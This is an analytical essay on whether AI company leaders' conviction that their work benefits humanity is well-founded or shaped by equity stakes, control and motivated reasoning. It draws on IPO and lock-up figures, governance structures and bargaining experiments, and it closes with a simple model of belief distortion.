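# Why AI lab leaders believe they are doing the right thing: financial incentives, self-justification and motivated reasoning

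## The question and the four possible answers

The heads of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies have said publicly that the technology they build could wipe out humanity. They still compete to build it, and several have become billionaires in the process. They also say that they do it for humanity's benefit. Some critics think the leaders have convinced themselves of this, and others think they are lying about either the danger or the benefit. Defenders reply that the leaders mean what they say and may well be right.

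Four companies are at the centre of the dispute. One is OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. It started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its co-founder Sam Altman runs it. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The term loosely means AI that matches or surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual work. In September 2026, Altman said the company was "unapologetically on Team Humanity", as Scribner reported in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (2026).

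Seven former OpenAI employees lead Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, according to The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026). Dario Amodei is its chief executive, and his sister Daniela is its president. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei writes that he works on AI because it "could dramatically raise the quality of human life", and that Anthropic tries to start a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety.

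Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, and its co-founder Demis Hassabis is chief executive. Its stated mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later fell out with it, started xAI in 2023 with the stated aim of understanding the universe. Musk argued at the time that a sufficiently curious AI would find humans too interesting to destroy.

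### Money and the stake

A leader's stake is everything they gain if the company succeeds, whether money, control, status or influence. The money comes mostly as equity, which is ownership of part of a company, held as shares or rights to shares. A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. It is an estimate of what the whole company would sell for, not a sum anyone holds in cash. In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells its shares on a stock exchange for the first time, which gives the shares a public price and eventually gives insiders an easy way to sell.

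Anthropic held its IPO on 19 November 2026. It sold shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). The shares closed that day at $97.17, so existing shareholders' stakes were worth 17% more on paper than at the offer price. At the offer price, each of the seven founders was worth about $20 billion, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (CBS News, 2026).

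Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose and whose directors must balance that purpose against the shareholders' financial interests. This legal form doesn't cap what shareholders can earn.

### What the leaders have said about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include Altman, Hassabis, both Amodeis, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and two co-founders of xAI. Signing committed them to very little. Altman had criticised an earlier open letter that asked for a pause in development, and Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out that the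 new statement did not ask for one.

*Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects several of their starker individual statements. Altman wrote shortly before co-founding OpenAI that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Legg put the chance that humanity would die out in the first year after AI reached roughly human level at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Amodei put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent.

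Musk has warned about AI for longer than most, and *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) revisits his best-known warning. In March 2024, at a technology conference called the Abundance Summit, Musk put the chance of AI ending humanity at about 10 or 20 percent. Senator Ted Cruz says Musk gave him the same range, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Маск* (2026) that in December 2026 Musk still listed AI, along with natural disaster and world war, among the things that could bring humanity to the edge of extinction.

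Altman's tone has varied more. Some months after signing the 2023 statement, he told an interviewer that he did not think humanity would go extinct. By September 2026 he was saying that AI could go very badly in two ways, through loss of human control or through a concentration of power in one person, company or country.

That month the leaders also began to ask for a slower pace. Amodei called for one on 12 September, and Altman and Musk quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, all four of the biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours. They were not proposing to stop, and two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a halt or pause infeasible and undesirable.

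These numbers look very high to people in other trades. *Making Sense of the Death Race* points out that bridge engineers aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. The low end of Amodei's range is ten thousand times higher. Amodei objects to comparisons that treat the chance of an AI disaster as fixed. He argues that the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, so a careful company can lower it for everybody. That answers the bridge engineers only if careful companies really do lower the risk, and the head of such a company would like to believe that they do.

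The evidence on catastrophic AI risk is unsettled, which leaves plenty of room for people to believe what they would like to be true. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) found no consensus on how likely any of the catastrophe scenarios is. It quotes the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 independent experts advised on, as calling the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control "unusually ambiguous".

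### Motive, reason and rightness

People who argue about these leaders often confuse three things: a leader's motive for acting, the reason the leader gives when asked, and whether the act is right. Whether an act is right depends on its effects and on what the leader owes to others.

John Stuart Mill separated motive from rightness in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He argued that someone who saves a drowning stranger does the right thing even if they hope to be paid. By the same logic, proof that an AI founder wanted to be rich would not show that the company does harm. Sincerity does not show that someone is right, either. Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes, seems to have sincerely believed that huge doses of vitamin C could cure everything from cancer to heart disease, and he kept promoting them despite contrary evidence.

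People's stated reasons can also differ from their motives without anyone lying. *Making Sense of the Death Race* observes that AI researchers now often justify their work by saying that China would otherwise get there first, a version of the replacement argument (if we do not build it, someone less careful will). According to the essay, nobody said this when OpenAI began. If so, the China argument cannot have motivated the founders in 2015. Showing only that people adopted the argument later does not refute it, and it could still be a good reason to carry on in 2026.

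### Four explanations

The belief to explain is that it is good, all things considered, for the leader's company to build AI. One way to sort the explanations is to imagine the same leader with the same knowledge but without the shares, control, status or influence, and ask what that person would believe about the work and what they would say about it.

| Explanation | What it claims | Belief without the stake | Speech without the stake |
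|---|---|---|---|
| Well-founded conviction | The leader believes the work is good because the evidence supports it | The same | The same |
| Motivated conviction | The leader sincerely believes it, and the stake tilts the weighing of evidence | Weaker, or gone | More doubtful, in line with the weaker belief |
| Strategic speech | The leader says what is useful and does not fully believe it | The same private doubts as now | Closer to the private doubts |
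| Selection | People who already held the belief are the ones who found, join and stay at AI companies | The same | The same |

Motivated conviction depends on motivated reasoning, in which people search for and weigh evidence in a way that favours the conclusion they want, usually without noticing. They believe what they say, so checking whether they are sincere would not reveal the bias.

Well-founded conviction and selection have identical entries in the last two columns because the stake does not change the leader's mind in either case. Telling them apart requires looking at people who are not leaders. Suppose a thousand people know the field well, and a hundred of them conclude that the best course is to build AI carefully. If all the founders come from that hundred, every founder will be sincere and none will hold the belief because of money. But an outsider could not use the founders'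 agreement with one another to judge whether the hundred or the other nine hundred were right.

"Without the stake" must mean that the leader never had it. A founder who gave away every share tomorrow might still hold a belief that the shares had helped to form, so giving them away would not alone show that they hadn't influenced the belief.

The size of the distortion matters too. Suppose a leader puts the chance of catastrophe at 15 percent but would have said 30 percent without the stake. The bias changes the decision if the leader would go ahead only when the chance is below 20 percent, but not if the cut-off is 40 percent.

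Amodei says that Anthropic believes AI can be built safely, and that it would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. That promise depends on the belief changing, and the four explanations concern whether it would change if the evidence did. A leader with a motivated conviction could make the same promise sincerely and carry on, never noticing that the evidence had turned against the belief.

People who accuse the leaders of strategic speech disagree about whether they exaggerate the danger or understate it. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports the charge that OpenAI and Anthropic exaggerate it to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour the companies already in front. It also quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. Coxon alleges that executives tone down their phrasing for the press,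 and reports hearing the same people "express fear privately". Two researchers still at Anthropic backed Coxon, and one, Samuel Marks, added that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

These are insiders vouching for insiders, though Coxon had at least quit the job. The charge of exaggeration also has a problem, because other executives with much to gain from excitement about AI have not used the same tactic. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fear of an AI takeover close to hysteria, and in 2023 Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dismissed it.

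Several explanations can be true of the same person. A leader might believe on good evidence that AI will speed up medicine, believe that their own company is the careful one partly because they have a financial stake in it, and give reporters a calmer account than they give colleagues. Selection and motivated reasoning also combine easily, since a company can recruit people who already believe in its work and then pay them in shares.

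*Making Sense of the Death Race* describes a state of mind that fits none of the four explanations neatly. People can accept an argument in the abstract and repeat it in public, yet never picture its conclusion happening to their friends. The essay's main evidence is Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The essay presents this reading as a guess. It also accompanies a book whose case looks stronger if the leaders look deluded, so its authors have a stake too, and the same four explanations apply to them.

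### Two invented founders

Suppose Ruth owns a tenth of an AI company and correctly believes that its presence makes the whole industry safer. The truth of her belief does not show how she came to hold it. Her conviction is well-founded if she studied how competitors responded to her company's safety rules and would have reached the same view on a professor's salary. If she instead made up her mind on thin evidence because she wanted the belief to be true, her conviction is motivated, even though it happens to be correct. Whether Ruth is biased and whether her company makes the industry safer are therefore separate questions, and answering one does not settle the other.

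Daniel's case is harder. As a student with no money, he published essays arguing that AI would be dangerous and that careful people ought to build it. Ten years later he founded a company, and seven years after that he became a billionaire. His defenders say the fortune cannot have caused the belief, because the belief came first. Amodei gives a similar account of himself. He says he entered the field in 2014 and was working on the risks of AI well before Anthropic existed. A paper published in 2016 confirms that he was working on those risks by then.

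The belief came before the fortune, so the fortune itself cannot have caused it. The hope of a fortune could still have caused it, as could the hope of something other than money, such as status, which also counts as a stake. *Making Sense of the Death Race* suggests that by 2015 talk of world-ending AI could already bring a talented executive attention and tens of millions of dollars in funding.

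The early essays also don't show why Daniel has kept his belief since. After founding the company, he may have seen evidence that would have changed the mind of someone with nothing to lose. His history also fits selection, because students who concluded that nobody should build the technology did not go on to found companies. To choose between these explanations, we would need to know how Daniel reacted to bad news once he held shares, and how people who had shared his early views but never held shares interpreted the same news.

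## What the leaders own and when they can sell it

A founder like Daniel would lose more or less money from bad news depending on how many shares he holds and when he may sell them. This information is public for Anthropic's founders, because a company has to disclose its insiders' holdings before an IPO. OpenAI has postponed its listing, so the best figures for its leaders come from court testimony.

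### Anthropic's seven founders

*Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) takes the founders' share counts from Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement that an American company files before it lists. On 30 September 2026, Tom Brown had the most, about 244 million shares, and Sam McCandlish the fewest, about 232 million. Dario Amodei had about 241 million. Such an even split is unusual for a Silicon Valley start-up. Together the seven held about 1.69 billion shares, roughly 10 percent of the company. Benjamin Mann, who has also been at Anthropic since its founding, does not appear in the ownership table, so the size of his stake is unknown.

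Each of the seven founders sold 3,378,378 shares in the IPO for about $280 million, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). At $74 a share, the middle of Anthropic's advertised price range, those shares would have sold for almost exactly $250 million, so the founders seem to have chosen a dollar amount first and calculated the number of shares from it. Heavy demand then pushed the price to $83, which added about $30 million to each founder's sale.

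Each founder sold only about 1.4 percent of their shares. *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that each kept 237 to 241 million shares, while *Anthropic七位创始人IPO套现近20亿美元* (凤凰网, 2026) gives 239 to 242 million. A figure of 240 million is close enough for estimating how a change in the share price affects each founder's wealth.

Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, values Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, based on the $83 share price that the company and its banks set on 18 November. Quiroz-Gutierrez values it at around $1.1 trillion, based on a price of about $85. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that 13.4 billion shares exist, which are worth $1.1 trillion at $83. The $1.5 trillion figure is larger because it is "fully diluted", meaning that it also includes shares people could still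 obtain, for example by exercising options or converting loans to the company into stock. The difference doesn't affect a founder's wealth, which depends only on the share price and the founder's own holding.

Anthropic's stock first traded publicly at $111.50, but four trading sessions in, it closed below the IPO price. It fell to $73.85 that week before recovering, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). By 3 December it had closed at $121.04, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026).

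| Moment | Share price | Value of 240 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| IPO price, 18 November | $83.00 | $19.9 billion |
| First public trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $26.8 billion |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | $23.3 billion |
| Close, 24 November | $81.91 | $19.7 billion |
| Lowest point, week of 23 November | $73.85 | $17.7 billion |
| Close, 30 November | $106.45 | $25.5 billion |
| Close, 3 December | $121.04 | $29.0 billion |

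Each founder became about $11 billion richer on paper in the less than two weeks between the stock's lowest point and the 3 December close. The next morning, the stock reached a record $124.17 but had dropped to $114.44 by 9:47, 17 minutes after the market opened, according to the Chinese technology site 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*. That drop cut the value of each founder's holding by about $2.3 billion.

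### How unsold shares tie a founder to events

Suppose Anthropic's tests find something dangerous in a new model, and the company delays the release by three months. Investors revise their estimate of Anthropic's future profits and offer more or less for its shares, which immediately changes the value of a founder's holding. The change affects the founder's cash only when they sell, and only if the price has not moved back by then.

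A founder with 240 million shares gains or loses about $2.9 billion when the price moves 10 percent from $121.04. A 1 percent move, which a large technology stock can make on a quiet day, is worth about as much as the cash each founder took out in the IPO. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, though the pledge isn't binding. If they honour it, a 10 percent move still changes what each keeps by about $600 million.

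A delay doesn't necessarily lower the share price. Investors might expect it to lose sales, or they might expect it to prevent expensive accidents. A founder who still holds shares has a reason to prevent a scandal or disaster that would drive customers away. But shares can't fall below zero, so the founder can't lose more than their value on them, however much harm a disaster does.

A made-up example shows why that limit matters. Suppose releasing a model on schedule has a 99 percent chance of raising the share price by 10 percent and a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that makes the shares worthless, while delaying it leaves the price unchanged. For a founder with $29 billion in shares, the release has a 99 percent chance of gaining $2.9 billion and a 1 percent chance of losing $29 billion, which is an average gain of about $2.6 billion. That average is the same whether the disaster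 only bankrupts Anthropic or also kills a million people. The founder may have strong reasons to care about those deaths, including conscience and their own survival, but owning the shares gives them no additional financial reason to.

The founders also stand to lose less on their shares from some kinds of caution than from others. If Anthropic slows down alone, customers can go to OpenAI or Google, but it would lose fewer of them if every company slowed down. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone and accepting one only across the industry. That position helps protect the value of the founders' shares, but a founder with no shares could also favor it if they thought slowing down alone would achieve little, so we can't infer the motive from the position alone.

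### The lock-up

After an IPO, insiders usually have to wait through a lock-up period before they can sell their shares. The lock-up is mainly meant to prevent heavy selling from driving down the price. Lock-up agreements normally also bar insiders from making trades that would protect them if the price fell.

Anthropic's founders have the longest lock-up of any holders. It lasts up to 365 days from the prospectus of 18 November 2026, according to Canelakes, but may end somewhat earlier, after the company reports its results for the third quarter of 2027. Novaknown, a little-known site that cites the final prospectus, reports that each founder may sell 29 percent about 180 days after the debut, in mid-May 2027. That would be about 70 million shares each, worth $8.4 billion at the 3 December price.

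Other holders can sell sooner. Directors, officers and staff other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. MarketWatch lists four more releases between 15 December and 2 February, which together let holders sell about 1.3 billion shares, and another 1.7 billion can be sold soon after Anthropic reports its results for 2026. If many of those holders sell, the price may fall before the founders can sell any more shares. Employees can partly avoid that risk by selling earlier.

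The timing of a safety decision matters to a founder in different ways depending on how long its effect on the price lasts. Suppose a delayed model lowers the price by 10 percent for two months, after which the price recovers. Suppose also that the founder sells each batch of shares as soon as the lock-up allows. Starting from $121.04, the delay would have these effects:

| When Anthropic announces the delay | Fall in the founder's paper wealth | Cash the founder actually loses |
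|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | $2.9 billion | Nothing, since the price recovers before the founder can sell |
| Early May 2027 | $2.9 billion | About $0.8 billion, on the 29 percent sold in mid-May |
| Early November 2027 | $2.1 billion | $2.1 billion, on the remaining 71 percent |

A temporary fall in the share price costs the founders the most in autumn 2027, just before they can sell most of their shares. A permanent fall costs a founder the most before mid-May 2027, when the founder still has all 240 million shares, and less after each sale.

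A founder who expects the price to recover can wait, and a temporary fall then costs them nothing. The pressure is strongest on someone who wants cash by a certain date or has promised it to somebody. It is also strong on someone who has already fixed the dates of their sales. Many executives do this because American law forbids insiders to trade on important information that the company has not published, such as a delay it has not announced. A trading plan adopted before they learn such information lets them sell set amounts on set dates. Directors and officers must wait at least 90 days after adopting a plan before the first sale, so Dario or Daniela Amodei would have to adopt one by about mid-February to start selling in mid-May.

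The long lock-up has some merit, because a founder who can't sell for a year gains little from a burst of excitement that fades in a month and bears the loss from any problem that comes to light within the year. But the founder still has a financial interest in the share price when the lock-up ends.

### The founders' votes

Anthropic's seven founders have 240 million shares each, but their power over the company comes from a single special share, known as Class F. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders belong to a company called Founder LLC, which holds that share. It carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, but no right to profits. As Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*, nobody can outvote the founders on those matters by buying ordinary shares.

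The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects and removes a majority of Anthropic's directors, so the Class F share does not let the founders choose most of the board. Their votes count towards electing the rest. Anthropic set up the trust to keep the company's public purpose in view, and the trustees have no financial interest in the company. In an ordinary company the board can dismiss the chief executive, so on paper the trust has a good deal of power over Amodei.

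Mowshowitz doubts that the trust is in control. On his reading of the S-1, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and will largely run Anthropic until enough of them leave, at which point the trust takes over. If he is right, a founder who thinks the others have good judgment has a non-financial reason to stay. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that the structure may shield long-term research from impatient investors, but leaves a few people to decide how Claude behaves.

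Because the votes and the profits come from different shares, a founder can sell or give away ordinary shares and reduce their financial stake without a matching loss of control. The IPO sale left the 50.1 percent voting stake unchanged.

### OpenAI

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). The testimony was part of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk's attorney asked Brockman why he had not donated most of the stake to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and confronted him with an entry from his private journal. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said in court that his stake was worth about $7 billion. Sutskever left in 2024 and founded a competitor, but he still stands to gain if OpenAI succeeds.

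On paper, then, Brockman is about as rich as an Anthropic founder, but his shares are harder to price and to sell. They have no daily market price, and holders of OpenAI stock mostly have to wait for the company to arrange a sale, as it did in October 2025, when current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to outside investors.

Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI and that his pay was enough to cover health insurance. The board discussed giving him shares in 2024, but he received none in the company's reorganisation in October 2025. The reorganisation does not prevent a later grant, and hoping for one would also give him a financial interest in the company.

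Altman is rich anyway, through investments in other firms. The Wall Street Journal estimated in 2024 that they were worth at least $2.8 billion. Some of those firms do business with OpenAI:

- Reddit, in which Altman was a large shareholder, agreed in May 2024 to supply OpenAI with data, and its shares jumped by more than 10 percent on the news. OpenAI said that another executive had led the negotiations and that its independent directors had approved the deal.
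- Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman invested $375 million in 2021, has negotiated to sell electricity to OpenAI.
- Cerebras, a chipmaker that Altman backed early on, won an order worth more than $10 billion from OpenAI in January 2026.

These holdings tie Altman's wealth to OpenAI's growth, though less tightly than OpenAI shares would. As OpenAI and its competitors grow, they need more electricity, chips and data. A decision to slow down could therefore cost Altman money, but outsiders can't estimate the amount as easily as they can for an Anthropic founder.

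OpenAI once limited what anyone could earn from its success. When it set up a profit-making arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and everything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the investment would otherwise have been worth $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. The cap was high and made no difference to anyone below it, but an investor who reached it would have earned nothing from further growth.

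The 2025 reorganisation replaced capped interests with ordinary shares, so holders like Brockman now gain from every further increase in value, however large. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company. It used to be due every dollar above the cap, but now has a claim to about 26 cents of each dollar, with the rest going to Microsoft, other investors and staff.

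### Musk and Hassabis

Musk's shares are worth far more than those of any of the other leaders, but a much smaller share of that wealth depends on AI. SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and went public in June. Before the merger, Musk owned about 42 percent of SpaceX and controlled about 79 percent of its votes. The merger valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so AI made up about a fifth of the combined company's value. On those values, if the AI business lost a tenth of its value, the whole company would lose about 2 percent, whereas Anthropic has no other business to offset a similar loss.

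That 2 percent would still cost Musk several billion dollars, more than one of Anthropic's founders would lose from a 10 percent fall, but the loss would be smaller relative to his wealth.

Google bought Hassabis's company, DeepMind, in 2014 for a reported £400 million, and he has worked for Google ever since. Any shares he holds are in Alphabet, Google's parent company, which earns most of its money from advertising. No public record shows how many he has. Alphabet also owns a large part of Anthropic, so its shareholders gain a little when Anthropic does well, even though Anthropic competes with DeepMind. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts the combined Anthropic stakes of Google and Amazon at about $316 billion, more than twice what Anthropic's seven founders hold.

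Hassabis has also had less formal control than the others. He runs the laboratory, but his employer can overrule or replace him. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more independence, and Google ended those talks in 2021.

### What a leader without shares still has to lose

The leader of a major AI company decides what thousands of skilled people build, how quickly they release it and how much they spend on making it safe. Governments ask for the leader's advice. Amodei was among the executives who went to the White House on 29 September 2026 to discuss AI, and he probably would not have been there if he had left his company. In 2024, ten years after selling DeepMind, Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for work he did while running it.

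Altman's dismissal in November 2023 is the best-known example. He had no OpenAI shares when the board removed him, yet he negotiated to get his job back and returned within five days. He may have enjoyed the power or thought the mission would suffer without him. Someone who sincerely believes the technology is dangerous, and that they would handle it well, has good reason to want control of it. Wanting control is therefore consistent with all four explanations.

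Control and status also tie leaders to their jobs differently from shares. A founder can sell shares and spread the money over other investments, or resign and keep everything they have earned, as Sutskever did. But a chief executive loses their authority when they leave the job, and can't sell or diversify it beforehand.

Suppose that Altman and one of Anthropic's founders each came to think that their company had become too dangerous. The Anthropic founder could resign and still have about $29 billion in shares, provided Anthropic carried on. Persuading Anthropic to stop would put most of that fortune at risk. Altman would lose his authority whether he resigned or persuaded OpenAI to stop.

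## How a financial stake changes what a person believes

A founder with $29 billion in shares has good reason to hope that the next model is safe to release. But people can't usually believe something just because it would suit them. Someone who wants a million dollars in the bank still accepts the balance on the screen. If motivated conviction explains what AI leaders think, their hopes must affect their beliefs without their noticing. Psychologists have a plausible account of how this happens, and a few experiments have tested it by varying only when people learn what they stand to gain.

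### How people reach the conclusion they want

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) sets out the account that most psychologists still start from. It distinguishes wanting the right answer to a question, whatever it is, from wanting a particular answer. Kunda argues that people who want a particular answer still try to be rational. Their preference changes where they look for support, but they accept the answer only if they can find a case that would persuade a neutral observer.

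Ruth, the invented founder, believes that her company makes the whole industry safer. When a reporter asks her whether that is true, she remembers the competitor that copied her company's safety rules. She doesn't think of the one that rushed out a model because hers was about to launch. Everything she tells the reporter is accurate, but if she had wanted the opposite answer, she might have remembered the rushed launch first.

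She also demands less evidence for claims she likes. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich says that people ask whether they *can* believe a claim they like, but whether they *must* believe one they dislike. One decent study is enough to accept the welcome claim, and one flaw in a study is enough to reject the unwelcome one. *The Mechanics of Motivated Reasoning* (Epley and Gilovich, 2016) argues that people reason their way to the beliefs they want, and that the reasoning has to look respectable to them.

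*Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) reviews an experiment in which college students guessed what graduates in various subjects earn and forecast their own earnings. The researchers then showed them the true averages. Students raised their own forecast by $347 for every $1,000 by which they had guessed too low, but cut it by only $159 for every $1,000 by which they had guessed too high.

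Other experiments on how people react to good and bad news have given less consistent results. There is stronger evidence that people avoid and forget unwelcome information. In one test that Bénabou and Tirole describe, people answered IQ questions. Two months later, they were six times as likely to remember solving a question they had got wrong as to make the opposite mistake.

People who reason this way don't feel biased. Kunda calls this the "illusion of objectivity". They see the case they have built, but not the facts they would have found if they had wanted a different conclusion. In 2002 the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named a related failing the "bias blind spot", in which people readily see biases in others but rate themselves as less biased than average. Pronin argues that this happens because we judge other people by what they do and ourselves by introspection,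 which doesn't reveal our biases.

So a leader who examines their own motives and finds only concern for humanity has learned very little about whether their financial stake affected their beliefs. The same is true of a critic whose reputation depends on AI being dangerous.

In Kunda's account, people still often accept conclusions they dislike when the argument is strong enough, so wishes have the most influence where the evidence is thin or mixed. An AI founder would struggle to believe that the company's models never make mistakes, because customers report examples every day. The founder's wishes can have far more influence on their estimate of the chance of catastrophe, because the evidence on that is unsettled.

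Intelligence may not protect people from motivated reasoning. Bénabou and Tirole cite studies in which people who were good with numbers were more likely than others to explain away unwelcome data on charged subjects such as gun control, though later attempts to replicate this have had mixed results.

A more serious difficulty is that an unbiased person can look biased. Suppose Ruth has learned from years of experience that her company is careful. She would then be right to doubt a report that it is reckless. In the 1970s, critics raised this objection to the whole field, arguing that what psychologists took for wishful thinking could be people sensibly relying on what they already believed. To rule that out, a researcher has to assign the stake at random, so that people with and without it start from the same beliefs on average.

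### Learning one's side before or after the evidence

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues had pairs of subjects negotiate a settlement over a traffic accident. The subjects read 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One subject played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they had 30 minutes to agree on a payment. If they failed, the payment was $30,560, the amount a real judge had set after reading the same material. Each side also paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. The actual stakes were small, at $1 in cash for every $10,000 in the case, according to Autor's *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006).

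Before negotiating, each subject guessed what the judge had awarded, and earned a $1 bonus if the guess came within $5,000. That gave them a reason to guess honestly. Some pairs learned which side they were on before they read the testimony. Others learned their side only after reading it and guessing, just before the negotiation.

When people knew their side while reading the testimony, the motorcyclists guessed about $18,500 more than the drivers did. When they learned their side only after guessing, the gap was about $6,900, which must have been chance. Of the pairs who knew their side while reading, 28 percent failed to settle, compared with 6 percent of the others. Both groups had the same money at stake in the negotiation and the same reasons to bluff, and differed only in whether they knew their side as they read. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*,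 repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely the same results.

Failing to settle meant paying the maximum in fees, so the bias in their guesses cost these people money and wasn't a deliberate tactic.

*Bribing the Self* (2020), by Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo, Marta Serra-Garcia and Roel van Veldhuizen, describes an experiment in a setting closer to business. Advisers recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a commission for recommending a particular one. Some learned about the commission before they compared the investments, and others afterwards but still before they gave their advice. The commission biased the advice more when advisers knew about it from the start, while they could still persuade themselves that the investment with the commission was also the better one. That extra bias looks like motivated belief, because an adviser willing to lie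 for the money could do so in either case.

For AI founders too, it matters whether they formed their views before or after they had a financial stake. Daniel, the other invented founder, formed his first view before he had any shares, but since his company began he has read all new evidence with a financial stake in the conclusion. Autor suggests that people find it easier to read new information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made, so Daniel's early view is somewhat protected from the influence of his shares.

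This protection is incomplete, though. In another experiment that Bénabou and Tirole describe, people predicted a series of events before learning which outcomes would pay them. They had a strong tendency to reverse predictions that implied a low payment, even though the experimenters rewarded accuracy.

Kunda reports experiments in which people judged information more fairly when they expected to have to justify their judgments to others, but only if they knew this before they saw the information. A board that waits until a chief executive has read the test results before asking hard questions may therefore be too late to change how the executive interprets them.

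Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, found one remedy that did work. They gave the same court case to 49 pairs of MBA students, who all knew their side from the start, and had some of them list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. Only one of the 23 pairs in the list group (4 percent) failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of the other pairs. The gap between the two sides' guesses was also smaller with the list, at about $4,700 rather than $21,800. The percentages are rough because there were few pairs, but the difference is large.

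In earlier work, the same researchers had only told people about the bias, and this had no effect. People expected the bias in their opponent but seemed to think they were immune themselves. This is the bias blind spot in a setting where it cost money. It also suggests that a leader who admits to a conflict of interest hasn't necessarily corrected for it. Writing out the best case that the company does harm, before deciding what to do, would be a more promising start.

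### A simple model of distorted belief

Some algebra helps to show when a stake should matter most. Suppose that a leader's belief differs from what the evidence supports by an amount *d*, the distortion. Each unit of distortion gives the leader a benefit *S*, which grows with the stake. The benefit could be hope about the future, an easier conscience or a more convincing manner with investors. The distortion also leads to worse decisions. A slightly wrong belief usually does little damage and a very wrong one does a lot, so let the cost be (c/2)·d², where *c* reflects how much an error costs the leader personally. The net benefit is then:

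S·d − (c/2)·d²

A little more distortion, d, adds to the benefit at the rate S and to the harm at the rate c·d. The net benefit is greatest where these two rates are equal, at d* = S/c. Nobody does this calculation in their head, but it shows roughly where a person's unnoticed habits of searching and judging would settle if they distorted beliefs more when that helped the person and less when it did harm.

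Suppose the evidence supports a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, and *d* is the number of percentage points by which a founder underestimates it. Let the stake S be 1.5, and let c be 0.5 if the founder personally bears all the harm from the error. The units are arbitrary. Then d* is 1.5/0.5, or 3, and the founder puts the chance at 27 percent. Doubling the stake would double the distortion to 6 points, and the founder would put the chance at 24 percent.

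Now keep the original stake, but suppose that other people pay part of the cost:

| Share of the cost the founder pays | c | Distortion d* | Founder's estimate | Total cost of the error | Cost to other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.5 | 3 points | 27% | 2.25 | 0 |
| Half | 0.25 | 6 points | 24% | 9 | 4.5 |
| A fifth | 0.1 | 15 points | 15% | 56.25 | 45 |

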